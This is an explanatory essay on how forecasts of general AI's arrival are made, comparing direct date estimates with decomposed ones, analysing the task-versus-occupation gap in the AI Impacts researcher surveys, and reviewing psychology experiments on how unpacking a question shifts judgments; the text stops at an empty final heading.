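# Forecasting when general AI will arrive: listing what must happen first versus naming a date

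## Two ways to ask when general AI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers have aimed at it since the field began in 1956. Estimates of when it will arrive now come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms, models of computing power and individual analysts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert estimates had moved over five years from around mid-century towards the near term. They also found that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. Nobody can yet choose a method by its track record, so readers have to judge a date by how the forecaster reached it.

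There are two broad ways to forecast when general AI will arrive. In a direct forecast, the forecaster names a date, or a probability of arrival by some date, without first breaking the question into parts. In a decomposed forecast, the forecaster lists the conditions, stages or quantities involved, estimates each, and computes the answer from those estimates. The two methods often give different dates, sometimes decades apart.

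The surveys run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, are the best-known direct forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Respondents who were asked when machines might outdo people at every task gave their forecasts as three numbers. Half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance by each of three fixed dates.

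*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is a decomposed forecast. It lists ten events that must all happen by 2043 and gives each a conditional probability, which assumes the earlier events have happened. It gives 60% to the invention of suitable algorithms and 16% to running costs falling below $25 an hour for work equal to one person's. Multiplying these two probabilities gives just under 10%, and multiplying by the other eight brings the total below 1%.

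### A timeline is a distribution over dates

People in the field use "timeline" to mean a forecaster's beliefs about when AGI will arrive. A timeline is a probability curve rather than a single year. It gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each date, which can only stay level or rise as the date gets later. The median date is where the curve crosses 50%.

Grace and colleagues built such a curve for each respondent by fitting a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, to the three numbers, and then averaged the curves. On the question about every task, the average reached 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reported that the same curve gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. The 2047 date alone doesn't show the fairly large chance of arrival within a few years or the long tail into the next century.

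An averaged curve also hides how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski pooled the answers to the question about tasks with those to a related question about occupations. For the chance of automation by 2048, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. He advises against reporting only a median year and suggests giving two points on the curve instead.

The median year in a forecast can differ from the most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for an explosive speed-up in AI progress from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story in 2027 partly because he still considered it the most likely year. A median later than the most likely year is normal for a distribution with a long right tail. For example, if an event has the same chance of happening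 each year until it happens, and the median wait is ten years, the most likely year is always the next one and the average wait is 14.4 years.

### What is supposed to arrive

Two forecast dates often refer to different events, so it helps to check this before comparing them. Four events recur in the forecasts.

In the AI Impacts surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys also cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well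 as capability, which contradicts the question's wording. If specialists can read the question that way, some respondents may have too.

AGI has no standard definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a stricter definition, under which programs must be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Some people have already claimed, using looser definitions, that AGI is here. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, rejected such a claim about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and added that she tries to avoid the term because it "practically begs to be watered down".

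Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this measurable by choosing a threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition concerns consequences, forecasts must allow for the time people take to put a technology to use. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, in which a capability first exists somewhere, then organisations deploy it, and then its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or security. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity in American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads much faster, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI. Still, an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

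Whichever method is used, a forecast should not put a stricter target earlier than a looser one. If event B cannot have happened by a given date unless event A has too, the probability of B by that date cannot exceed the probability of A, so B's median date cannot be earlier than A's.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives an example of direct judgments from an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In the survey, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists, defined as a system far better than the best human experts across many fields. The sample is small, but the second figure is lower, as it should be, because any superintelligence would also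 count as AGI.

The same ordering appears within a single computed forecast. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reported the December 2025 results of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its representative dates at the time were May 2031 for an AI that develops software almost by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. The group has since revised them.

Cotra's preferred milestone is stricter in a different way. She asks when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. This milestone includes deployment, since the robots must be in place.

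The rule applies only where one target contains the other, and neither AGI nor transformative AI contains the other. A company could have AGI in its laboratory for some time before much changed outside, and less general systems, used very widely, might transform an economy without meeting anyone's definition of AGI. Logic alone is therefore not enough to determine which will come first.

### Inside view and outside view

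Forecasters also distinguish between an inside view and an outside view, but this distinction only loosely matches the one between decomposed and direct forecasts. For Davidson, taking an inside view means mapping the steps needed to create AGI and estimating how long they will take, while taking an outside view means relying on how long comparable developments have taken in the past. A forecaster who splits AGI into steps may still estimate each step from history, and one who names a date directly may be drawing on a detailed picture of the steps or only on a sense of how often ambitious projects succeed.

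Davidson's own forecast shows what an outside view involves. He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the chance of success on the next attempt, after n failures and no successes, at 1/(n + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as a failed attempt gives n = 64 and a chance of 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing again in each of the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is

(65/66) × (66/67) × … × (80/81) = 65/81,

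or about 80%, which leaves 20% for success by 2036. Davidson distrusted the result, and with reason: the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years. He replaced the rule's starting assumption with figures drawn from comparable cases, among them the ambitious goals of other technical fields and past technologies that transformed society, and then allowed for the rapid growth in researchers and computing power. His central estimates came out at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his curve has no median date this century. He deliberately left out all evidence of how capable AI systems had become, and presented the figures as a starting point, to be adjusted for such evidence.

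Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the published timelines and found that the inside-view models gave shorter ones than the outside-view models, so working through the steps does not in itself push a forecast later.

### Four shapes of decomposition

A decomposed forecast needs a rule for combining its parts, and the rule depends on how the parts relate to the target. Below, T is the date the target arrives, and P(T ≤ t) is the probability that it has arrived by date t.

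The simplest rule fixes a date and lists the conditions that must all hold by then. If A₁ stands for "the first condition holds by date t", and so on for the others, the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(T ≤ t) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | all the others)

The vertical bar means "given that". The ten-event forecast for 2043 has this form. Its result applies only to that date, and the factors change with the date. Moving the date to 2100 raises the figure for algorithms from 60% to 85% and for running costs from 16% to 75%.

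A forecaster who wants a date rather than a probability can estimate a full distribution for the arrival of each prerequisite, that is, each condition that must hold before the target counts as reached. The target then arrives with the last of them, so its date is a maximum:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

P(T ≤ t) = P(T₁ ≤ t and T₂ ≤ t and … and Tₙ ≤ t)

If the prerequisites are independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the probabilities of the others, then for any single date the probability on the right is again the product of the individual probabilities.

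Some parts cannot start until others have finished. The date is then a sum of durations, counted from today:

T = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers successive milestones of this kind, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Adding the average duration of each stage always gives the average total, but adding the medians usually doesn't give the median total. When the stages have long-tailed durations, the sum of the medians gives too early a date. Simply adding durations gives too late a date if people begin work on one stage before completing the previous one.

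Finally, a forecaster can set a required quantity against an available one. Let R be the amount of something that AGI needs, typically computing power, and A(t) the amount available at date t. The target arrives when supply reaches the requirement:

T = the first date t at which A(t) ≥ R

P(T ≤ t) = P(A(t) ≥ R), as long as the supply never shrinks

Suppose AGI needs a thousand times the computing power available today. If the supply quadruples every year, the wait is about 5 years, and if it doubles, about 10. Being wrong about the requirement by a factor of ten moves the date by only 1.7 years in the fast case and 3.3 in the slow one. The weakness of this method is that it assumes nothing else will be missing once there is enough computing power.

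Actual forecasts combine these approaches. The AI Futures Project's first milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group dates this milestone by estimating the "effective compute" it requires, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It bases that estimate partly on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The later stages of the forecast follow from the first milestone.

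### Other routes to the same place

All four rules assume that the list describes the only way to the target. If there are several ways, each adds probability. For independent routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds by the date is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

so two routes at 30% each give 51%.

A commenter on the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* raised an objection of this kind. The forecast treats the automation of physical work as distinctively difficult. The commenter replied that, if so, the main path would be for AI to automate research and development first, with the resulting burst of research then producing the machines for physical labour. On this view, making the direct path harder shifts probability to the research-first path instead of removing it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how likely the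 research-first path is, but a fixed list of steps can omit that path.

The product of the listed probabilities equals the probability of general AI only when the conditions are all necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if general AI cannot arrive without it, and a set of conditions is sufficient if general AI must arrive once they all hold. If every condition is necessary but the list leaves something out, the product is too high, and the true probability lies at or below it. If the list is sufficient but describes only one of several routes, the product is too low.

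Whether a condition is necessary can depend on how general AI is defined. Running costs below $25 an hour are necessary if the definition includes that price. If a forecaster would also count a system that costs $40 an hour, the condition is unnecessary, and including it will give them a lower probability than the one they believe.

### Five prerequisites, each ten years away

A hypothetical example shows how much the relations between prerequisites can matter. Suppose AGI needs exactly five prerequisites, which together are enough. Each has a median arrival ten years from now and an exponential waiting time, so its chance of arriving in the next year stays constant until it arrives. The probability that a given prerequisite is in place after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/10), which is 50% after ten years, 75% after twenty, and 87.5% after thirty.

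If the five are independent, the probability that all are in place after t years is

(1 − 2^(−t/10))⁵

The probability is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, after ten years and 24% after twenty. The median is the time t at which the expression equals one half. The fifth root of 0.5 is 0.8706, so 2^(−t/10) must equal 0.1294, and t is about 29.5 years, compared with a median of ten years for each part.

Now suppose instead that all five arrive at the same time, perhaps because a single breakthrough produces them all. The median for the whole set is then ten years. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely averages the two curves and gets a median of about 20 years.

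Other relations between the same five waiting times spread the answers further.

| How the five events relate to the target | Median wait |
|---|---|
| Any one of them is enough, and they are independent | 2 years |
| All are needed, and they move together perfectly | 10 years |
| All are needed, with even odds on moving together or being independent | about 20 years |
| All are needed, and they are independent | about 29.5 years |
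| Each can start only when the previous one is finished, and durations are independent | about 67 years |

The last row also shows why medians do not add: five times ten is fifty, and the median of the total is 67.

These figures depend largely on long tails. If each prerequisite were certain to arrive between 8 and 12 years from now, with every moment equally likely, each would still have a median of ten years, but the last of five independent ones would have a median of 11.5. Waiting for the slowest item adds a long delay only when the forecaster is very unsure when each item will arrive and believes that their arrival times are independent.

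### When the two routes disagree

A coherent forecaster should reach the same date by either route, because the rules above are identities of probability theory. If AGI is simply the arrival of all five prerequisites, then "AGI by 2040" and "all five by 2040" describe the same event and must have the same probability. Someone who thinks the prerequisites are independent should answer 29.5 years when asked for a date directly, and someone who thinks they move together should answer ten, with or without the list. A person who says ten years directly but computes 29.5 from their own estimates has made a mistake somewhere. The direct answer may have ignored the wait for the slowest item, or the estimates of the parts may be wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show where the mistake is.

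Sometimes a person's two answers differ because they are about different events, and both can be sound. Someone who says "AGI in ten years" may be picturing software that does most office work. The list they are then given includes a price per hour and robots that can do physical jobs, so their estimates for those items describe something harder to achieve.

In other cases the forecaster has combined the parts wrongly. In the example where everything moves together, the first prerequisite has a probability of 50% and each of the others has a probability of 100% given the first, so the correct product is 50%. A forecaster who enters 50% five times gets 3% instead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* warns against using unconditional probabilities in such a product, and concedes that under its structure "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed". Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage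 fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into stages and multiplying probabilities that are too low. Forgetting a prerequisite, by contrast, makes the product too high.

The remaining possibility is a framing effect, in which people give different answers about the same event depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's 50% date as 2042 for machines that do every task and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation seems to be made of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, or close to it.

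## Researcher surveys that ask about tasks or about occupations

The newest survey's two dates are 56 years apart, and earlier surveys also found a large gap. AI Impacts has asked researchers the same pair of questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and each time those who answered about occupations gave a 50% date more than fifty years later than those who answered about tasks. The occupation question comes at the end of a short series about particular jobs, and the task question doesn't, so the gap could come from thinking about the parts before judging the whole. But the questions differ in other ways too, and some of those differences could produce a gap by themselves.

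### Who answered, and how

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues, and 15% of the people it contacted took part. Grace and colleagues found that widening the pool had no notable effect on the opinions recorded, so the shift in forecast dates since 2022 probably reflects a real change of view in the field.

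The newest results appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For this round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies. The team analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when they were published. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

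Most questions go to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents, according to an October 2025 guide for AI Impacts by Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Because the groups were chosen at random, their views should be much the same on average, so a gap of decades between their answers must come from the questions. Skipping is too rare to explain the gap. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped one, about when machines could take over the occupation of AI researcher.

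AI Impacts collects forecasts in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents fill in numbers of years for given probabilities. In the fixed-years format, they fill in the chances for given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each person keeps one format throughout the survey. The gamma curve fitted to a respondent's three points has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes near the points instead of through them.

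### Two definitions

Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The survey defines FAOL in two steps. It first applies the same standard to a single occupation, then requires that every occupation meet it. It then restates the result: whatever the occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people.

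Taken literally, this wording gives no reason to date FAOL later than HLMI, and if anything it makes FAOL the easier target. The FAOL definition calls an occupation "the task", so an occupation ought to count among the "every task" of HLMI. FAOL also requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work, while HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" it.

The two questions are introduced differently. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the occupations of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would become fully automatable. They then had to think of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last, before giving their dates for all occupations.

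| | HLMI question | FAOL question |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | Every task | Every occupation |
| Run-up | No series about particular jobs | Dates for four occupations, then a guess at one of the last |
| Stated assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None |
| Instruction on feasibility | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |

### Four rounds of answers

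The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put HLMI 45 years away and FAOL 122 years away. The table gives the forecasts from all four rounds as calendar years.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
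| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts, Portfolio's among them, give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts later made small changes to its code and data cleaning, which moved the date to 2060.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date barely moved, while the FAOL date became 26 years later. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date became 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The drop in the FAOL date was probably not due to chance, since Grace and colleagues got a p-value of 0.0052 when they tested it on the fixed-probabilities respondents. Still, HLMI and FAOL are two names for the same event, so the gap between their dates should not widen and then narrow like this, and the FAOL date seems much less stable than the HLMI date.

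The gap is far smaller at lower probabilities. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curves reached a 10% chance in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL. Counted from the survey, the waits were about 4 and 14 years for a 10% chance, and 24 and 93 years for a 50% chance. The FAOL waits were three to four times as long at both points, so the FAOL respondents seem to have stretched the whole timescale instead of adding a fixed number of years.

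### Tasks, occupations and physical work

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that people think an occupation involves more than its tasks. For example, a head teacher draws up timetables, interviews staff and calms angry parents, but a machine that could do each of these on request might still be unable to run a school for a year. A respondent who thinks of a "task" as work lasting an hour or a day could reasonably expect HLMI well before FAOL.

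HLMI's definition covers every task, including running a school, but respondents may have had smaller tasks in mind when they answered. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, and each date could be a fair answer to the question its respondents thought they were answering. The published data can't settle this, because nobody asked respondents how big a "task" they were imagining.

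The word "occupation" may also make people think of bodies and tools, while "task" makes them think of software. The preceding questions may encourage this, since driving a truck, operating on patients and working in a shop all involve physical work.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents thought would be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Apart from healthcare, these are mostly desk jobs, and construction and repair did not make the top five. Respondents may have overestimated how hard their own work is to automate, since the top category is their own field.

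The survey also asked for dates for 39 specific tasks, and here too physical work did not come last. Respondents put wiring a new house 17 years away, writing a high-quality machine-learning paper 19 years away, and proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals 22 years away. If they saw physical work as the main obstacle, they should have put the wiring after the theorems. Wiring is only one task, and a robot that can wire a new house might not be able to wire an old one, but physical work seems to be at most a small part of the explanation.

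### Adoption and disruption

Some respondents may have answered when machines will replace workers rather than when they could. Grace and colleagues suggested that people might read adoption into FAOL, based on AI Impacts' experience of testing its questions by having people think aloud as they take the survey. The word "occupation" brings to mind employers, contracts and licences in a way that "task" doesn't. Even specialists can make this mistake, as Sarma and colleagues did when they described FAOL as requiring deployment.

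Adoption might account for the whole gap. If so, respondents in 2023 expected roughly 69 years to pass between machines being able to do all work more cheaply than people and machines actually doing it. That is a long time, since even the gains from electricity in factories took only two to four decades. But universal adoption is a very demanding target, because one occupation that kept its human workers would be enough to delay it, and a respondent could reasonably expect some occupations to do so for a century. Adoption is therefore a serious candidate, and probably the easiest one to test, since AI Impacts could ask people after the question whether they had in mind what machines can do or what they actually do.

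The HLMI question also includes the condition that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question does not, so anyone who fears a war or an economic collapse has to allow for it when answering about FAOL but can set it aside when answering about HLMI.

The 2023 curves give a rough check on how much this could matter. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that the whole difference comes from disruptions that would rule it out. Then

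P(FAOL by 2037) = P(no disruption) × P(HLMI by 2037, given no disruption)

The left-hand side was 10%. The HLMI curve had already reached 20% by 2031, so the last term was more than 20%. The probability of no disruption must then be below 50%, which means the respondents would have to think it more likely than not that something will derail science before 2037. The calculation treats two averaged curves as if they belonged to one person, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But only an extraordinarily pessimistic group of researchers would produce the gap this way, so the missing condition probably explains only a little of it.

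### Thinking of the hardest job first

The remaining difference is in what respondents were asked beforehand. Just before the FAOL question, they had named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The date for all occupations is the date for the last one, so this step directed their attention to the date they needed. The HLMI answer depends on the last task in the same way, but nothing prompts respondents to think about that task. They may instead give the date when they expect AI to be generally better than people.

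Overlooking the slowest item can matter a great deal. Suppose every occupation becomes automatable after an exponential waiting time with a median of 24 years, which was the wait for HLMI in 2023, and suppose the waits are independent. With ten such occupations, the probability that all are automatable after 93 years is

(1 − 2^(−93/24))¹⁰ ≈ 0.49

So if occupations were automated independently, ten would be enough to turn a 24-year wait for any one of them into the 93 years that respondents gave for FAOL. Real occupations are far from independent, because one advance in AI would help to automate many of them at once, so the true effect must be smaller. But the calculation shows that a person could make an ordinary forecast for any one job and still put FAOL in the next century.

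On this account, the earlier questions correct a mistake, and the later date is the better one. But the same answers would also fit if the questions introduced a mistake, because dwelling on the hardest job one can think of may make automation seem harder than it is. A respondent who has just imagined a machine as a judge or a research mathematician may give too little weight to how much else would have changed by the time only those jobs were left.

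The survey can't separate these accounts, or show that the run-up had any effect at all. In 2023, everyone who answered about FAOL had first gone through the run-up, and everyone who answered about HLMI had read the condition about disruption. Random assignment shows that one whole package of questions led to later dates than the other, but not which item in the package was responsible. To find out, AI Impacts would have to give the FAOL question to some people with the four jobs and the search for the last one, and to others without them, keeping every other word the same. Psychologists have run such experiments on unpacking, though mostly with much more everyday questions than the future of work.

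Even a clean result would not be evidence about fully decomposed forecasts. The FAOL respondents made estimates for four occupations and then gave a date for FAOL directly, and nobody combined the occupation estimates by a rule. The 2016 answers also look like direct judgments rather than calculations, because they are such round numbers. The median respondent in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years and a 90% chance within 200 years.

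### Checking the answers against each other

The respondents' dates for single tasks can also be used to check their date for HLMI, which covers every task and so can't arrive before the last of them. In 2023, of the 39 tasks, the one they expected to take longest to achieve was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, at 27 years. Yet they expected HLMI in 24 years, three years before machines could do a task that it includes.

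The three-year gap is small, and differences in respondents and definitions could explain it. About 250 people answered about each task, and most of the HLMI respondents were not among them. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whereas HLMI requires machines to beat human workers on quality and cost. The HLMI standard is stricter about cost, which should make its date later. But it may be looser about open problems in mathematics, because human workers have also failed at those and a machine might outdo them without solving any.

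The respondents expected the slowest of the 39 tasks by 2050, close to the HLMI date and 66 years before the FAOL date. FAOL respondents most often named computing and mathematics as the field of the last occupation to be automated, yet the survey's hardest tasks in that field were all expected within 12 to 27 years. For FAOL to take until 2116, either these occupations must involve something that none of the listed tasks captures, or the last few must take a very long time to automate.

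What respondents expect after HLMI also fits badly with a long delay before FAOL. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answer gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within thirty years of HLMI. In 2023, 282 people estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions thirty years after HLMI, and their median was 60%. That is a more demanding target than FAOL, so the answer implies a median delay of under thirty years. The two published dates were 69 years apart. The difference between two medians need not equal the median delay, so this isn't a strict contradiction, but it is hard to explain a gap more than twice the expected delay that way.

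In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, Zvi made the same objection more bluntly. He asked whether respondents really expected AI to outdo people at everything and the world to then "effectively sit on that for several generations". For two of those generations, he pointed out, AI systems would be doing the AI research, better and more cheaply than the respondents themselves. He suspected that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

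The changes between rounds also suggest that respondents did not work out their HLMI and FAOL dates from their dates for individual tasks. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the tasks in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents moved 21 of them earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year, but they moved HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48. A few very slow tasks missing from the list could in principle have moved enough to explain the difference. It seems more likely that respondents formed an overall impression of where AI was going, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out between the two surveys, changed that impression much more than they changed respondents' views of specific tasks such as folding laundry.

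### Years or probabilities

The survey's comparison between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions is much cleaner than its comparison between tasks and occupations, because both groups answered about the same target, with the same definition and the same assumption about science. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and filled in years put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those who were given fixed years and filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

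This is a framing effect in the strict sense, and it is as large as many disagreements between rival forecasters. The question's format mattered more than where respondents had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from other regions. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight, combining 17 and 34 years into the published figure of 24.

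The format matters less for the trend, since respondents gave earlier dates than before whichever set of answers one uses. Even the later figure of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that AI Impacts got from both formats together in 2022.

The fixed-years format is a particular problem for FAOL, because the last date respondents normally see is 50 years ahead, while the published 50% date in 2023 was 93 years ahead. A respondent might give a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. These answers lie almost exactly on an exponential curve, one of the gamma curves, which reaches 50% after 97 years. That date comes from the shape of the curve rather than from anything the respondent said, and a different family of curves through the same points could give a quite different date. The problem is milder for HLMI, since its 50% date falls well within the 50 years. This may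 be one reason why the FAOL date has changed so much from round to round.

Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They note that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the answers differ so widely that most must be wrong. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. They argue that averaging many noisy guesses can still give a useful answer. That works when people's errors cancel out. An error caused by the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so a larger sample makes the average more precise without correcting it.

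### Pooling the two questions

In his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski noted that people report the HLMI date far more widely than the FAOL date, although both come from the same survey. He pooled the two sets of answers, as if both questions asked about a single event, and got a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

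The averaged HLMI curve alone reaches the same two points in 2031 and 2110. The pooled forecast is later at the early end, as expected after adding the FAOL answers. It is slightly earlier at the late end because Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date, whereas Grace and colleagues take the mean.

For example, if three researchers give a 2%, 10% and 60% chance of automation by some early date, the mean is 24% and the median is 10%. If they give 30%, 90% and 98% for a much later date, the mean is about 73% and the median is 90%. A minority with extreme views raises the mean for early dates and lowers it for later ones, so averaging produces a flatter curve with a longer tail than taking the median does.

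The choice between mean and median made a large difference in the 2016 survey. The median respondent gave FAOL a 10% chance within 50 years, by 2066, but the averaged curve reached 10% before 2037. The averaged curve took longer to reach 50%, at 122 years compared with the median respondent's 100. Neither method is simply correct, because the mean keeps the views of people who expect something unusual, while the median stays closer to what a typical researcher believes.

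Whether pooling makes sense depends on what caused the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are one event and the wording biases answers in both directions, a figure in between is a reasonable guess. If many FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, pooling mixes forecasts of two things, and the HLMI answers alone would be a better guide to what machines will be able to do. If the HLMI respondents forgot about the slowest tasks to automate, the pooled date is still too early because it includes their answers.

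## Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

The AI Impacts surveys can't isolate the effect of thinking about particular jobs first. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments that come closer to isolating such effects. They ask two groups about the same event or task, spell out its parts for only one group, and compare the answers.

Listing the parts of a judgment changes people's answers, and whether the answers go up or down depends on what is listed. People give an event a higher probability after reading about ways it could happen, and a lower one after reading about ways it could fail to happen. They often predict that a task will finish later once they have listed the work left to do. A vivid story can make them overlook how many separate things must happen for it to come true.

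### Faults missing from a list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied what people do when a list leaves something out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The one in this study showed why a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

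Another group of mechanics saw the same tree with three main branches missing. They should have added all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but they added only half. If the missing branches accounted for 40 cases, the mechanics would have added 20 to "all other problems" and spread the other 20 over the faults they could still see. People who weren't mechanics made a much larger error. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about a subject also adjusted better for missing branches, though still not fully.

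Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two. Someone listing reasons why general AI might not arrive by 2040 could therefore make hardware look like a bigger obstacle just by entering chips and electricity separately. But the disagreement between the two groups doesn't show which tree gave the better estimates, which would have to be checked against records of real breakdowns.

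### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation for results like these. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The "support" for a description is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. If A describes the event in question and B the alternative, the judged probability of A is

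P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. Unpacking means spelling out the parts of an event or task before asking for a judgment about the whole. It reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent, so it can add support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the separate ways in which A can happen

For example, suppose a forecaster's support for "general AI arrives by 2040" is 2 and their support for "it doesn't" is 3. Their judged probability of arrival is 2/(2+3), or 40%. This probability can change even if the forecaster learns nothing new. If someone describes several routes to general AI and this raises the first figure to 3, the probability rises to 50%. If someone instead describes several obstacles and this raises the second figure to 4, it falls to 33%.

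The experiments confirmed both predictions. People judged an event more likely when Tversky and Koehler broke it into parts, and less likely when they broke the alternative into parts. People's probabilities added up to 100%, as they should, when there were only two possibilities, but to more than 100% when there were more. This excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, such as the number of cases in a hundred.

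A list of prerequisites for general AI unpacks the possibility that it does not arrive, because the lack of any one prerequisite would be enough to prevent its arrival. Support theory therefore predicts that reading such a list will lower a forecaster's probability that general AI will arrive, while reading a list of possible routes will raise it. This gives some psychological backing to Yudkowsky's complaint about the multiple-stage fallacy. But the lower probability could still be more accurate if the forecaster had been overlooking real obstacles.

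### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

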